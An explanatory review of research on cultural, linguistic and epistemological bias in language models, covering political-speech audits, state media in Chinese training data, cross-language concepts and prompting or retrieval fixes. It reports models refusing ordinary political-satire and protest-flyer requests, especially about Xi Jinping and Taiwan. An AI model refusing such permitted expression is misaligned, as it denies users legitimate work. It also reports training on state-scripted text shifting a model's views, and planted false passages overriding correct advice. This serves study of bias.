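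In a separate test without options, most models proposed a collaborative solution, often in more than 75 percent of answers. Human choices were spread more evenly, but people had to choose among four options, which usually represented four different styles, while the models gave open-ended answers. The result also seems to conflict with Barkin's account, in which models neglect harmony in favor of the individual. The two could be compatible, since "collaborating" in the American scheme means pursuing one's own interests as well as cooperating.

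### Western categories and pro-Western opinions

A model's answer can favor a non-Western community and still describe it in Western terms. Suppose a village settles a land dispute by musyawarah and someone asks a model whether the meeting went well. The four answers below are invented.

| | Favorable to the meeting | Critical of the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Western category | It was democratic, because turnout was higher than in most council elections. | It was undemocratic, because nobody held a secret ballot. |
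| Local category | It was good musyawarah, because the poorer families spoke and could accept the result. | It was not real musyawarah, because the headman announced agreement before anyone could object. |

An opinion test can separate favorable answers from critical ones, but it doesn't show whether those answers rely on a local category. Making the model more favorable to the village would not make it better at recognizing a bad musyawarah.

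The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how complicated the opinions alone can be. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about online content and is financed by a trust that Meta funds. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, in English from an Australian internet address. The test covered ten jurisdictions, five of which enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses.

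Models refused 34 percent of requests for a protest flyer or satirical limerick about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III every time. It refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one refusal it said it would also decline to write one against "any other political leader".

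Refusal rates differed greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions and 16 percent about permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent and zero percent, and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group. Some of the figures for Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models are unreliable. For example, according to the Board's text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but one of the Board's tables gives a refusal rate of 25 percent for Taiwan.

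Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Taiwan protects political speech, so its laws are a less likely explanation for the refusals. The model may have learned to treat some places as sensitive regardless of their laws. The Oversight Board could not determine whether the refusals came from training data, post-training or company policy.

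The models' stated opinions showed a different pattern. The models were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of permissive jurisdictions, which looks like a pro-Western, or at least pro-democratic, lean. But they were also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against restrictive governments. They often cited danger rather than approval. The reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of 232 such answers, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its usable answers, even though the questions were in English.

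A single score for "Western bias" would combine praise for elected governments with a reluctance to criticize unelected ones. It would also be a poor measure of the models' categories, because the prompts supplied them. Requiring a yes or no answer to "Should I support the King?" doesn't test whether a model can accurately describe what kingship means in Thailand. Thais themselves have protested to demand reform of the monarchy, so refusing to write the flyer isn't a sign of respect for Thai culture.

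### A government's framing in Chinese text

Non-English text can give a model a local category that comes from the state rather than from ordinary speakers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process for China, from the training data to the models' answers, in six studies published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*.

The researchers compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, some from newspapers and the rest from an official study app. They found that 1.64 percent of the CulturaX documents, or more than 3.1 million, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.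 Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

The training data of commercial models apparently included such text too. Waight and colleagues gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, and the models correctly completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases.

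In the most informative study, researchers changed the training text directly. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages that included neither. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were, almost 80 percent of the time, more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two sets also made answers more favorable, but by less.

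When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered in Chinese that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied this and said that China's socialist system was a form of democracy that fully reflected "people's democracy". Both the opinion and the category changed, since "democracy" in this answer no longer requires competing parties. An auditor therefore can't assume that every departure from Western usage is an improvement.

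Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with the answers translated into one language. For questions about China, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. When another model judged the answers, the figures for China were 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

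The difference between languages could have causes other than state media. Chinese writers may be more favorable to their government than English-language writers are, even without a script, and even the random web pages made Llama 2 more favorable. The training experiment shows that scripted news has an additional effect. But Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese, so a few thousand articles may have changed it more than they would change a large commercial model. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

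The team's comparison of English with 37 other languages showed that the pattern extends beyond China. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same link with media freedom in a later audit of a newer model, GPT-5.5. The audit covered 38 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language.

These findings make adding more text in the local language a less straightforward remedy. A developer who added Chinese web pages to reduce a Western skew could also add official framing, which would be most common in documents about politics. An auditor who treats a model's answers in Chinese as the authentic standard for judging its answers in English faces the same problem.

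### The same crisis in English and Turkish

Language doesn't always have an effect in the same direction. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models act out an invented maritime dispute based on the one between Greece and Turkey. Each model played one role in ten games in English and ten in Turkish, with five rounds per game. GPT-4o scored the 586 usable statements for coercive language, from 0 (cooperative) to 1 (highly coercive).

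| Model | Role based on | English | Turkish | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Greece | 0.645 | 0.765 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.480 | 0.185 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | An international council | 0.870 | 0.755 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | France and the EU | 0.834 | 0.770 | No |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Russia | 0.445 | 0.385 | No |
| GPT-4o | Turkey | 0.505 | 0.520 | No |

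Llama 4 became more threatening in Turkish, while Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 became less so. The effect of language therefore differed between models, even between the two Western ones, Llama 4 and Gemini.

The experiment can't show that the models caused the difference, because each model always played the same role. Turkish text may portray Greece as an adversary, which could have made any model in the Greek role more aggressive. Mehmetcik tried to check this by predicting the effect of each role, and three of the six predictions failed. Roles therefore probably don't explain the whole pattern, but they could still explain Llama's results. Ten games per language is also a small sample, and nobody checked whether GPT-4o scores Turkish and English threats by the same standard.

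Mehmetcik suggests that Gemini benefited from better multilingual post-training, but the study didn't test this. In an earlier version of the experiment, GPT-5.5 became much more coercive in Turkish. Mehmetcik attributes the lack of a clear effect in GPT-4o to improvements OpenAI made between the two models, but GPT-4o is the older one, so the comparison gives no evidence of improvement over time.

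Coercion is partly a matter of tone, so a model could threaten war in Turkish while using the same idea of sovereignty as in English. To test whether the concepts also change, an auditor could have each model play every role in both languages. Bilingual raters would then record separately how threatening each statement is, which side it favors, and whose idea of sovereignty it uses.

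## Testing ideas about knowledge, reasoning and evidence

An *epistemological category* is a concept that people use to decide what counts as knowing something, what counts as a good reason, or which sources are worth citing. Two people can agree on every fact about a beginner on a ski slope and still disagree about whether she knows how to ski, because they differ on what counts as knowing how. These categories are harder to audit than categories such as "depression" or "democracy" because people seldom state them. A model applies one whenever it marks a student's answer, explains a colleague's behavior or picks a reference.

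### Knowing how to ski

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something is just a way of knowing facts. Some of their arguments rely on the grammar of English. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, draw on a survey in which ordinary speakers of English and Japanese judged two stories:

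- *Ski.* Someone who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about it. Of the Japanese speakers, 68 percent said this person knows how to ski. Of the English speakers, 19 percent did.
- *Karaoke.* Someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Here 79 percent of English speakers said the person has the know-how, and 17 percent of Japanese speakers did.

The most likely explanation for the results is that the Japanese and English expressions for "knows how to" cover different things. An earlier linguistic analysis found that the Japanese one concerns how a person *should* do something, while the English one is closer to being disposed to do it. A bad translation is unlikely, because two professional translators had checked the survey's wording, and when Mizumoto and colleagues ran such sentences through DeepL and ChatGPT-4o in both directions, "knows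 how to" almost always came back as "knows how to". A general readiness to say yes can't explain the results either, since the Japanese speakers were more willing than the English speakers to say yes about skiing but less willing about singing.

One could reply that if one sentence is true and the other false, the translation must be wrong. A translator could avoid the problem in this story by writing "she knows how skiing is done", but that works case by case, and "knows how to" remains the standard equivalent. Neither group has made a mistake about skiing or about its own language.

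Mizumoto and colleagues gave the stories to four chat systems between June and September 2024, and then to GPT-4o itself, the model used by both ChatGPT-4o and Copilot. The table shows how often each answered yes.

| | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Karaoke, English | Karaoke, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most human speakers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
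| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o itself | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 26 of 100 | 0 of 20 |

Copilot matched both groups of speakers here, although it failed a parallel story about swimming in Japanese. ChatGPT and Claude said no to the Japanese ski question and to Karaoke in both languages. The English concept does not explain these answers, because a model using it would have said yes to Karaoke in both languages. The two models may have required training as well as ability, which matches neither group of speakers.

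Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the gap between Copilot and ChatGPT to different training policies at Microsoft and OpenAI. Hidden instructions or settings could also explain it. Most of the figures come from five runs, and their developers have since replaced all of these systems.

The study's more lasting contribution is to identify a choice that designers of every multilingual test have to make. *Cross-linguistic consistency* requires the same answer to the same question in every language. *Folk consistency* requires the answer that speakers of each language would give. On the ski story, no model can satisfy both with a bare yes or no, and an auditor who translated the English answer key would mark most Japanese speakers wrong. When the researchers pointed out such contradictions, Copilot conceded them but did not settle on one answer, while Gemini defended its different answers in three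 conversations, all in Japanese. A model allowed to answer in a sentence could do better by explaining how usage differs.

### Analytic and holistic answers

The language of a prompt might also affect which reasons a model tends to choose. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) asked GPT the same questions in Chinese and English, and repeated the test with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Some questions were about social values. The others used a distinction from cultural psychology between an *analytic* style of reasoning, based on rules and individual traits, and a *holistic* one, based on context and relationships.

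MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes tasks in which two models judged whether someone's behavior came from personality or from the situation, solved logic puzzles, and estimated how likely things were to change. The researchers also checked whether answers took context into account and gave a range instead of a single figure. On these measures, both models were more holistic in Chinese than in English.

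The evidence for cultural tendencies in language models comes from few questions. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, count 12 stories about personality and situation, four logic items and four items about change. They wrote 30 items for each of these three tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. The language of the prompt had no significant overall effect on the results of any task. They conclude that the reported tendencies are artifacts of particular models and tasks.

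Sun and Wang's retest also has problems. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang could not repeat the study exactly. Sun and Wang also made every model justify its answers, which could suppress a quick, intuitive response. For the stories about personality and situation, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction moves English answers toward the Chinese pattern, so they would have predicted little difference between languages here. But GPT, ERNIE and Qwen responded to these stories differently in English and Chinese.

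Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, ran GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a hundred times per condition, using image generators from the same two companies for the drawing task. The table compares the effect of prompting in Chinese with the pattern psychologists have reported in people.

| Measure | Pattern in people | Effect of a Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
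| Objects in a drawn landscape | East Asians include more | Same pattern |
| Height of the horizon | East Asians draw it higher | No clear effect |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | East Asians mention more | Reversed |
| Blaming the individual | North Americans do so more | Same pattern |
| Blaming the group or situation | East Asians do so more | Same pattern |
| Pairing a seagull with the sky, not with a dog | East Asians do so more | No clear effect |

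Two of the three matches come from one task, in which the models explained why an employee kept arriving late. Lu and colleagues reported a difference on the same kind of question, and GPT and ERNIE remained sensitive to language on it in Sun and Wang's retest. So the language of the prompt probably does change how these two models explain behavior. The results don't support the broader idea that a Chinese prompt switches on a Chinese way of thinking. Hu and colleagues call the mixture "machine culture", but the term doesn't explain the inconsistency.

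The cause is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues plausibly point to cultural patterns in the training text. MIT Sloan adds that the models process Chinese prompts directly in Chinese, but research on latent language is divided and doesn't support so strong a claim. A preferred style of explanation is also different from a standard of evidence, since a model could give situational explanations more often in Chinese while applying the same standard of proof in both languages.

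### Naming a culture in the prompt

A metaphor can imply a theory of what a thing is. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five concepts: time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt specified one of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil) or no culture. Twenty runs of each combination produced 600 metaphors, all in English. The researchers then converted each metaphor into a vector and measured the distances between the vectors.

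The evidence that the model's default metaphors are American is weaker than the headline finding suggests. Comparing the United States with four other countries on five concepts gives 20 tests. The default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones in six tests, closer to the other country's in two, and about equally close in twelve. The tests covered one model, and nobody from the five countries judged the results.

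In 17 of 20 runs about death in India, the model's metaphor was a clay pot that shatters, so that the air inside rejoins the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. For China, most answers described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old Chinese idiom. *Metaphors We Compute By* concludes that models often express a dominant framework in local terms, but the clay pot counts against this, because it carries an Indian idea about the self. The answers about death in India are still too narrow, because the model used one school of philosophy to represent a country that also has some 200 million Muslims. Its answers about success in India were more varied, ranging from stepwells to hand-woven textiles to musical training.

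Another epistemic convention is how firmly a writer should state a claim. Earlier research found that abstracts in Chinese-language linguistics journals contained fewer hedges and more words that strengthen a claim than abstracts in English-language journals. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, write 270 research article introductions, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the nationality from the model's internal states.

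At layer 18, the probe was right 96.8 percent of the time. A classifier given only the words of the text did no better than chance. The finished texts did not differ significantly by nationality in grammar or hedging. The "Chinese" writers hedged in 8.3 percent of sentences and the "British" writers in 6.6 percent.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model encodes culturally distinct patterns of writing that mostly don't appear in the text it produces. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have detected the instruction itself, since the prompt named the nationality and a model's internal states carry information from the prompt while it writes. Their checks, which included shuffling the labels and testing on different kinds of prompt, don't rule this out. As they acknowledge, the probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detected. The experiment does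 show that telling this model to write as a Chinese scholar hardly altered how it hedged its claims.

### Effects on writers and on the range of answers

A model's habits matter more if they affect its users. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for leave. GPT-4o suggested how to continue the sentence for 65 of the participants, and the others wrote unaided.

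With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 would mean identical. The accuracy of a classifier that guessed the writer's country fell from 90.6 to 83.5 percent overall and from 82.9 to 60.0 percent on the emails alone. The emails mention no festivals or dishes, so the suggestions seem to have changed style as well as topics.

To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with suggestions in one country with unaided essays from the other. Indian essays moved toward unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays moved toward unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small. Indians also took more of their text from the suggestions (53 percent, compared with 42 percent for Americans), which could explain part of the difference. The significance tests overstate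 the certainty because they treat thousands of essay pairs as independent, although the essays come from 118 people.

Any single program that finishes everyone's sentences would make their essays more alike, even if it had no cultural bias, so the experiment needed a third group whose suggestions came from a model adapted to Indian usage.

The choice of festival changed little. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first, yet 5 of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of the 24 without. The descriptions changed more noticeably. One unaided writer explained Diwali through worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the honoring of cows. A writer with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes and family gatherings. The second account contains no errors, but it omits the religious reason for the festival and reads like an outsider's description. The researchers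 chose these examples as illustrations, and one writing session can't show whether anyone changed how they think about Diwali.

For readers, the worry is that everyone gets the same few claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 systems and 155 topics, which included people and events from 12 countries:

1. They put each topic into 200 requests, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, and collected 1.7 million responses.
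2. A model split the responses into about 70 million separate claims.
3. A program grouped claims that meant the same thing, by checking whether each implied the other.
4. They calculated the diversity of the claims about each topic, using a measure that ecologists apply to species:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of all claims that fall in group *i*. If a model makes four claims equally often, *D* is 4. If it makes one of them 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, *D* falls to about 2.6, which means its claims are about as varied as if it made only two or three equally often.

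Every model was less diverse than Google search. The most diverse model, GPT-5, had an average diversity score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top Google results on the same topics, up to 40 pages per topic. The method probably understates the diversity of the search results. But diversity had risen since late 2022 in most model families, though not in Qwen. This rise counts against the common claim that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn. Giving models web pages to draw on raised their diversity considerably. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

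A high diversity score is not always good, since a false claim adds as much diversity as a true one. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) avoids this problem by proposing a definition that counts only valid answers, and that includes explanations and routes of reasoning. In the two domains tested, leading models often returned to a small set of standard answers where many others would have been valid. This definition suits the study of epistemological categories better, but someone has to decide which reasons are valid, and that may be the point in dispute.

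To find out whose claims the models repeat, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' answers for eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English article significantly more for five countries and the local one significantly more for none. The prompts were in English, so a fairer test would repeat them in the local languages. English articles may also be longer, which would give the answers more text to match.

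A model that cites what it finds on the web depends on the search engine's choice of sources, so the question of which sources are worth citing remains. When Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, models tended to gain more from web pages on topics where the search results were more varied (r = 0.73 across 12 countries and a group of general topics).

### The argument from epistemic injustice

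Some philosophers hold that such narrowing wrongs people as well as misinforming them. They usually start from the work of the British philosopher Miranda Fricker, who defined *epistemic injustice* as a wrong done to someone as a knower. In *testimonial injustice*, a listener believes a speaker too little because of prejudice. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people lack a concept they need to make sense of their own experience. For example, before the concept of sexual harassment existed, women struggled to say what was wrong with how some men treated them at work.

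Helm, Bella and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and language technology*, apply the idea of epistemic injustice to language technology. They define *language modeling bias* as a preference for certain languages in a technology's design. A system with this bias can describe powerful cultures precisely but be unable to express ideas that matter to other cultures. They argue that some projects that extend models to neglected languages keep the same design, so covering more languages won't necessarily help. Researchers can test whether a system can express a particular idea, but calling its inability to do so an injustice is also a moral judgment.

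In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) makes the stronger claim that models gradually wear away concepts people already have, a process called *generative hermeneutical erasure*. The main example comes from the Akan people, who live mostly in Ghana and speak of *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four general questions, including "What gives life to the body?", and none of the answers mentioned an Akan concept.

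| Step | Kind of claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Models seldom use local concepts unless someone asks about them | Empirical | Some, including Mollema's four questions and Barkin's work on *malu* |
| People rely on models for explanations and trust them | Empirical | Mollema argues this from convenience and habit |
| Over time, people stop using their own concepts | Empirical | No direct evidence; Agarwal and colleagues found changes in text within one session |
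| People then cannot make sense of some experiences | Partly empirical, partly conceptual | An analogy with sexual harassment |
| This wrongs them | Moral | Depends on who caused the change and whether people chose it |

Mollema's four questions give little support to the first step because they didn't mention Ghana or the Akan. Mollema agrees that a model need not answer in Akan terms by default. A better test would be to ask the questions in Twi, an Akan language, and compare the answers with what Akan speakers say. Many of these speakers might not mention okra either, since most Ghanaians are Christian or Muslim.

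The argument depends most on the third step, and testing it requires a study that follows people for years. The study would also have to separate the influence of language models from that of schools, churches and television, which reached Ghana long before ChatGPT.

The analogy in the fourth step is imperfect because women once lacked a concept that nobody had yet articulated, whereas Akan speakers already have theirs. The injustice would be the loss of that concept, which someone still has to demonstrate. A foreign concept can also fill a gap, and the idea of sexual harassment, which spread from American English into many other languages, presumably helped women who had no local term for it. The spread of a category from one culture to another therefore can't be an injustice in itself.

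Mollema considers the objection that cultures share a great deal, and replies that erasure concerns only what they do not share. This reply clarifies the claim but gives no evidence that erasure is happening. Mollema also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. This is a clearer case of suppression than the Akan example, but it points to political control in China rather than Western training data.

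### Describing a belief and endorsing it

A different objection is that shared standards of evidence are worth keeping. A parent in Accra who asks about a child's fever needs to know which treatments work. Comparing treated with untreated patients is a good way to find out anywhere, and calling the method Western would insult the many Ghanaian doctors who use it. On this view, a model designed to show respect by giving every tradition's claims equal weight would fail people like this parent.

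This is right about factual claims, but it doesn't apply to the ski story. Japanese and English speakers agree that the beginner has read the books and never skied. Further evidence could show whether she would reach the bottom of the slope, but not whether to call what she has "knowing how". Neurasthenia is a mixed case, since trials can show whether a drug helps a patient but can't settle on their own what to call the illness.

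Shared standards do not justify a poor description either. A model can explain what Akan people have meant by *ntoro* and how the idea bears on a father's tie to his children, without presenting it as a finding of biology. It would be wrong to offer *ntoro* as a medical fact or to say that it is just an early name for genes. The second mistake is easy to make. The definition that Mollema quotes from English Wikipedia already calls *ntoro* the "spiritual-genetic aspect of the father". An accurate description would also report disagreements within the tradition, such as the dispute between the Ghanaian philosophers Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye over whether the Akan concept of *okra* refers to an immaterial soul.

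The single-concept test already asks a model to define a term and apply it to situations. An auditor can separate description from endorsement by adding a question about the evidence for a particular claim, such as a claim about what a child inherits from the father. Specialists in the subject should score that answer by the standard they would use for a claim from anywhere else. A verdict on whether the belief is true should earn no marks in the definition. When speakers disagree about a situation, a good answer explains whether they disagree about the facts or the meaning of the word.

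## Correcting answers without retraining the model

People who use a model or build a service on one usually can't retrain it, but they can change the instructions, the language of the prompt and the documents the model works from. If the model is open, they can also change its internal states. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on survey answers and everyday customs, not on contested concepts such as neurasthenia.

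### Naming the country

*Cultural prompting* adds a line such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" to a model's instructions. It takes almost no effort, and on average it moves the model's answers closer to those of people in that country. Luther and Brown tried it on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They had each model complete Hofstede's survey 50 times for each of six countries, then added up the model's distances from the country's real scores on the six cultural dimensions.

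Over all six countries, the total fell for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 1,037 to 792, or 24 percent. (The paper gives 31 percent, apparently because it divides by the smaller number.) Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six countries. The results also varied by country:

| Country named | Change in total distance, all eight models |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
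| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

The models had trouble even with a Western country. Every model that answered as a French person ended up closer to the United States than to France. Perhaps "France" mainly called up a generic Western profile.

The wording of the line matters too. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed sentence with instructions written by a program. The program had a second model propose instructions, kept those that worked best for one set of countries, and tried them on other countries. The table gives average distances from the real populations on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

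| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of ..." | Optimized instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimized instruction beat the fixed sentence for four of the five models. But the program minimized the same distance that the researchers used to judge the results, so the gain may not extend beyond the ten survey questions. Eren and colleagues also report that some instructions improved the average but worsened the results for particular countries.

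Advice is harder to correct than survey answers. *The Culture Within* tests three open models on 9,261 situations based on an online guide to customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should put aside to open later. Naming the country raised the share of free-text advice that matched the guide from 43.7 to 58.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 40.4 to 63.2 percent for Gemma 3 12B, and from 51.9 to 74.5 percent for Qwen3.5 27B. When the models chose between two options instead, they were right 76 to 87 percent of the time, so a multiple-choice test would make naming the country look more effective than it is.

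Asking a model to describe people may also work better than asking it to impersonate them. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 survey questions. For three of the four, asking how people in a country would answer worked better than telling the model the user's country or having it play someone from that country. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

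Cultural prompting typically fails by producing stereotypes. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) had five models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a line such as "I live in Turkey". With the line, the stories were more alike in all five models, and a model used as a judge rated them more stereotypical. A deployer can check for this by running the same prompt 20 times and counting repeated images, such as the clay pot that kept appearing in one model's metaphors for death in India.

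### Writing in the local language

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compares two ways to get culturally Chinese answers from a model: writing the prompt in Chinese and adding a line about nationality. It tests both on six models, again using Hofstede's survey.

| Prompt | Total distance from China | Change from plain English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,350 | |
| Chinese | 1,145 | −15% |
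| Chinese, naming China | 1,059 | −22% |
| English, naming China | 948 | −30% |

English prompts that named China worked best. But whatever the prompt, GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models still differed from China's scores by an average of more than 20 points per dimension.

A larger study, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2025), reached a similar conclusion after putting 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Naming a culture helped more than switching to its language, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. Neither method removed the models' lean toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

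Prompting a model in the local language can make its answers worse. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered agreement with the local population for nearly every model, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of the questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English. Zahraei and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked cultural knowledge or were worse at these languages.

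Results on other kinds of questions are no more encouraging. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgments changed with the language but only occasionally matched native speakers' values. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* found no significant overall improvement for symptoms of depression.

People who write in Arabic still need answers in Arabic. To check whether those answers omit national differences, a deployer can ask the model in Arabic how people in Iraq and in Sudan see the same matter, then have readers from both countries compare the answers.

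### Reasoning like an anthropologist

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested a more elaborate instruction called *anthropological prompting*. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the region, sex, age, class, education and marital status of real Egyptian respondents to the World Values Survey, and had it answer as each person. The new instruction asked it to reason about emic and etic perspectives, social background, personal experience, and time and place before answering.

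The share of answers identical to the real person's rose from 24.4 to 28.4 percent. A score that gave partial credit for close answers rose from 48.3 to 51.0. These figures are low partly because the researchers left out questions on which matching Egyptians and Americans had agreed. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-3.5 the questions in Arabic raised the share of identical answers from 23.4 to 28.6 percent. Llama 2, which was trained on little Arabic, did worse in Arabic.

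The ordinary prompt asked only for an option number, so any kind of reasoning may have produced the gain. Many current models already reason before answering, which could make the method less useful now. To test this, a deployer could compare the method with an equally long instruction to reason carefully, without the anthropology. The deployer can also watch for failures in which an answer discusses "emic perspectives" but reaches the same conclusion as before.

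### Giving the model local scholarship

In *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. For neurasthenia, the collection might include Chinese psychiatric textbooks, works by practitioners of Chinese medicine, patients' own accounts, and the writings of Kleinman and his Chinese critics. Each passage should keep its author, place and date, so that the model doesn't present a view from 1980 as current.

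The search itself can reintroduce the Western category. If the program turns a question about *shenjing shuairuo* into a search for "depression", it will mostly find papers on depression, so it should search for the original term as well as its translations.

*The Culture Within* shows that adding text to a prompt can improve a model's advice or make it worse. When the prompt named the country and gave the correct norm, 93 to 96 percent of the advice matched the guide. When it named the country but gave a false norm, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the figure fell to 18 percent for Llama, 16 percent for Gemma and 43 percent for Qwen, all lower than with no cultural information. When the researchers blocked the false statement's influence inside Llama, the figure rose from 18 to 58 percent, so the model often had the right answer but the false statement overrode it.

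These were single sentences stated as fact, and a scholarly article that qualifies its claims might mislead a model less. Still, anyone who adds retrieval to a deployed model should test it by planting a few false or outdated passages among the good ones and counting how often the model repeats them.

Retrieval can also supply several translations of a term at once. *Graphilosophy* (Do, Le-Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the Confucian Four Books, classics that shaped education and politics across East Asia. The system links 2,222 sentences of Classical Chinese to Vietnamese translations, a dictionary and 80 expert commentaries. Users ask it questions through Google's Gemini.

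When no single Vietnamese word matches a Chinese term, the system keeps the Chinese term, offers several approximate translations and adds commentary. For example, *ren* (benevolence) is usually translated as *nhân*, which has Buddhist connotations that the Confucian term lacks. The commentary explains *ren* as the totality of the virtues. *Li* covers social norms broadly, while its Vietnamese equivalent emphasizes ceremony.

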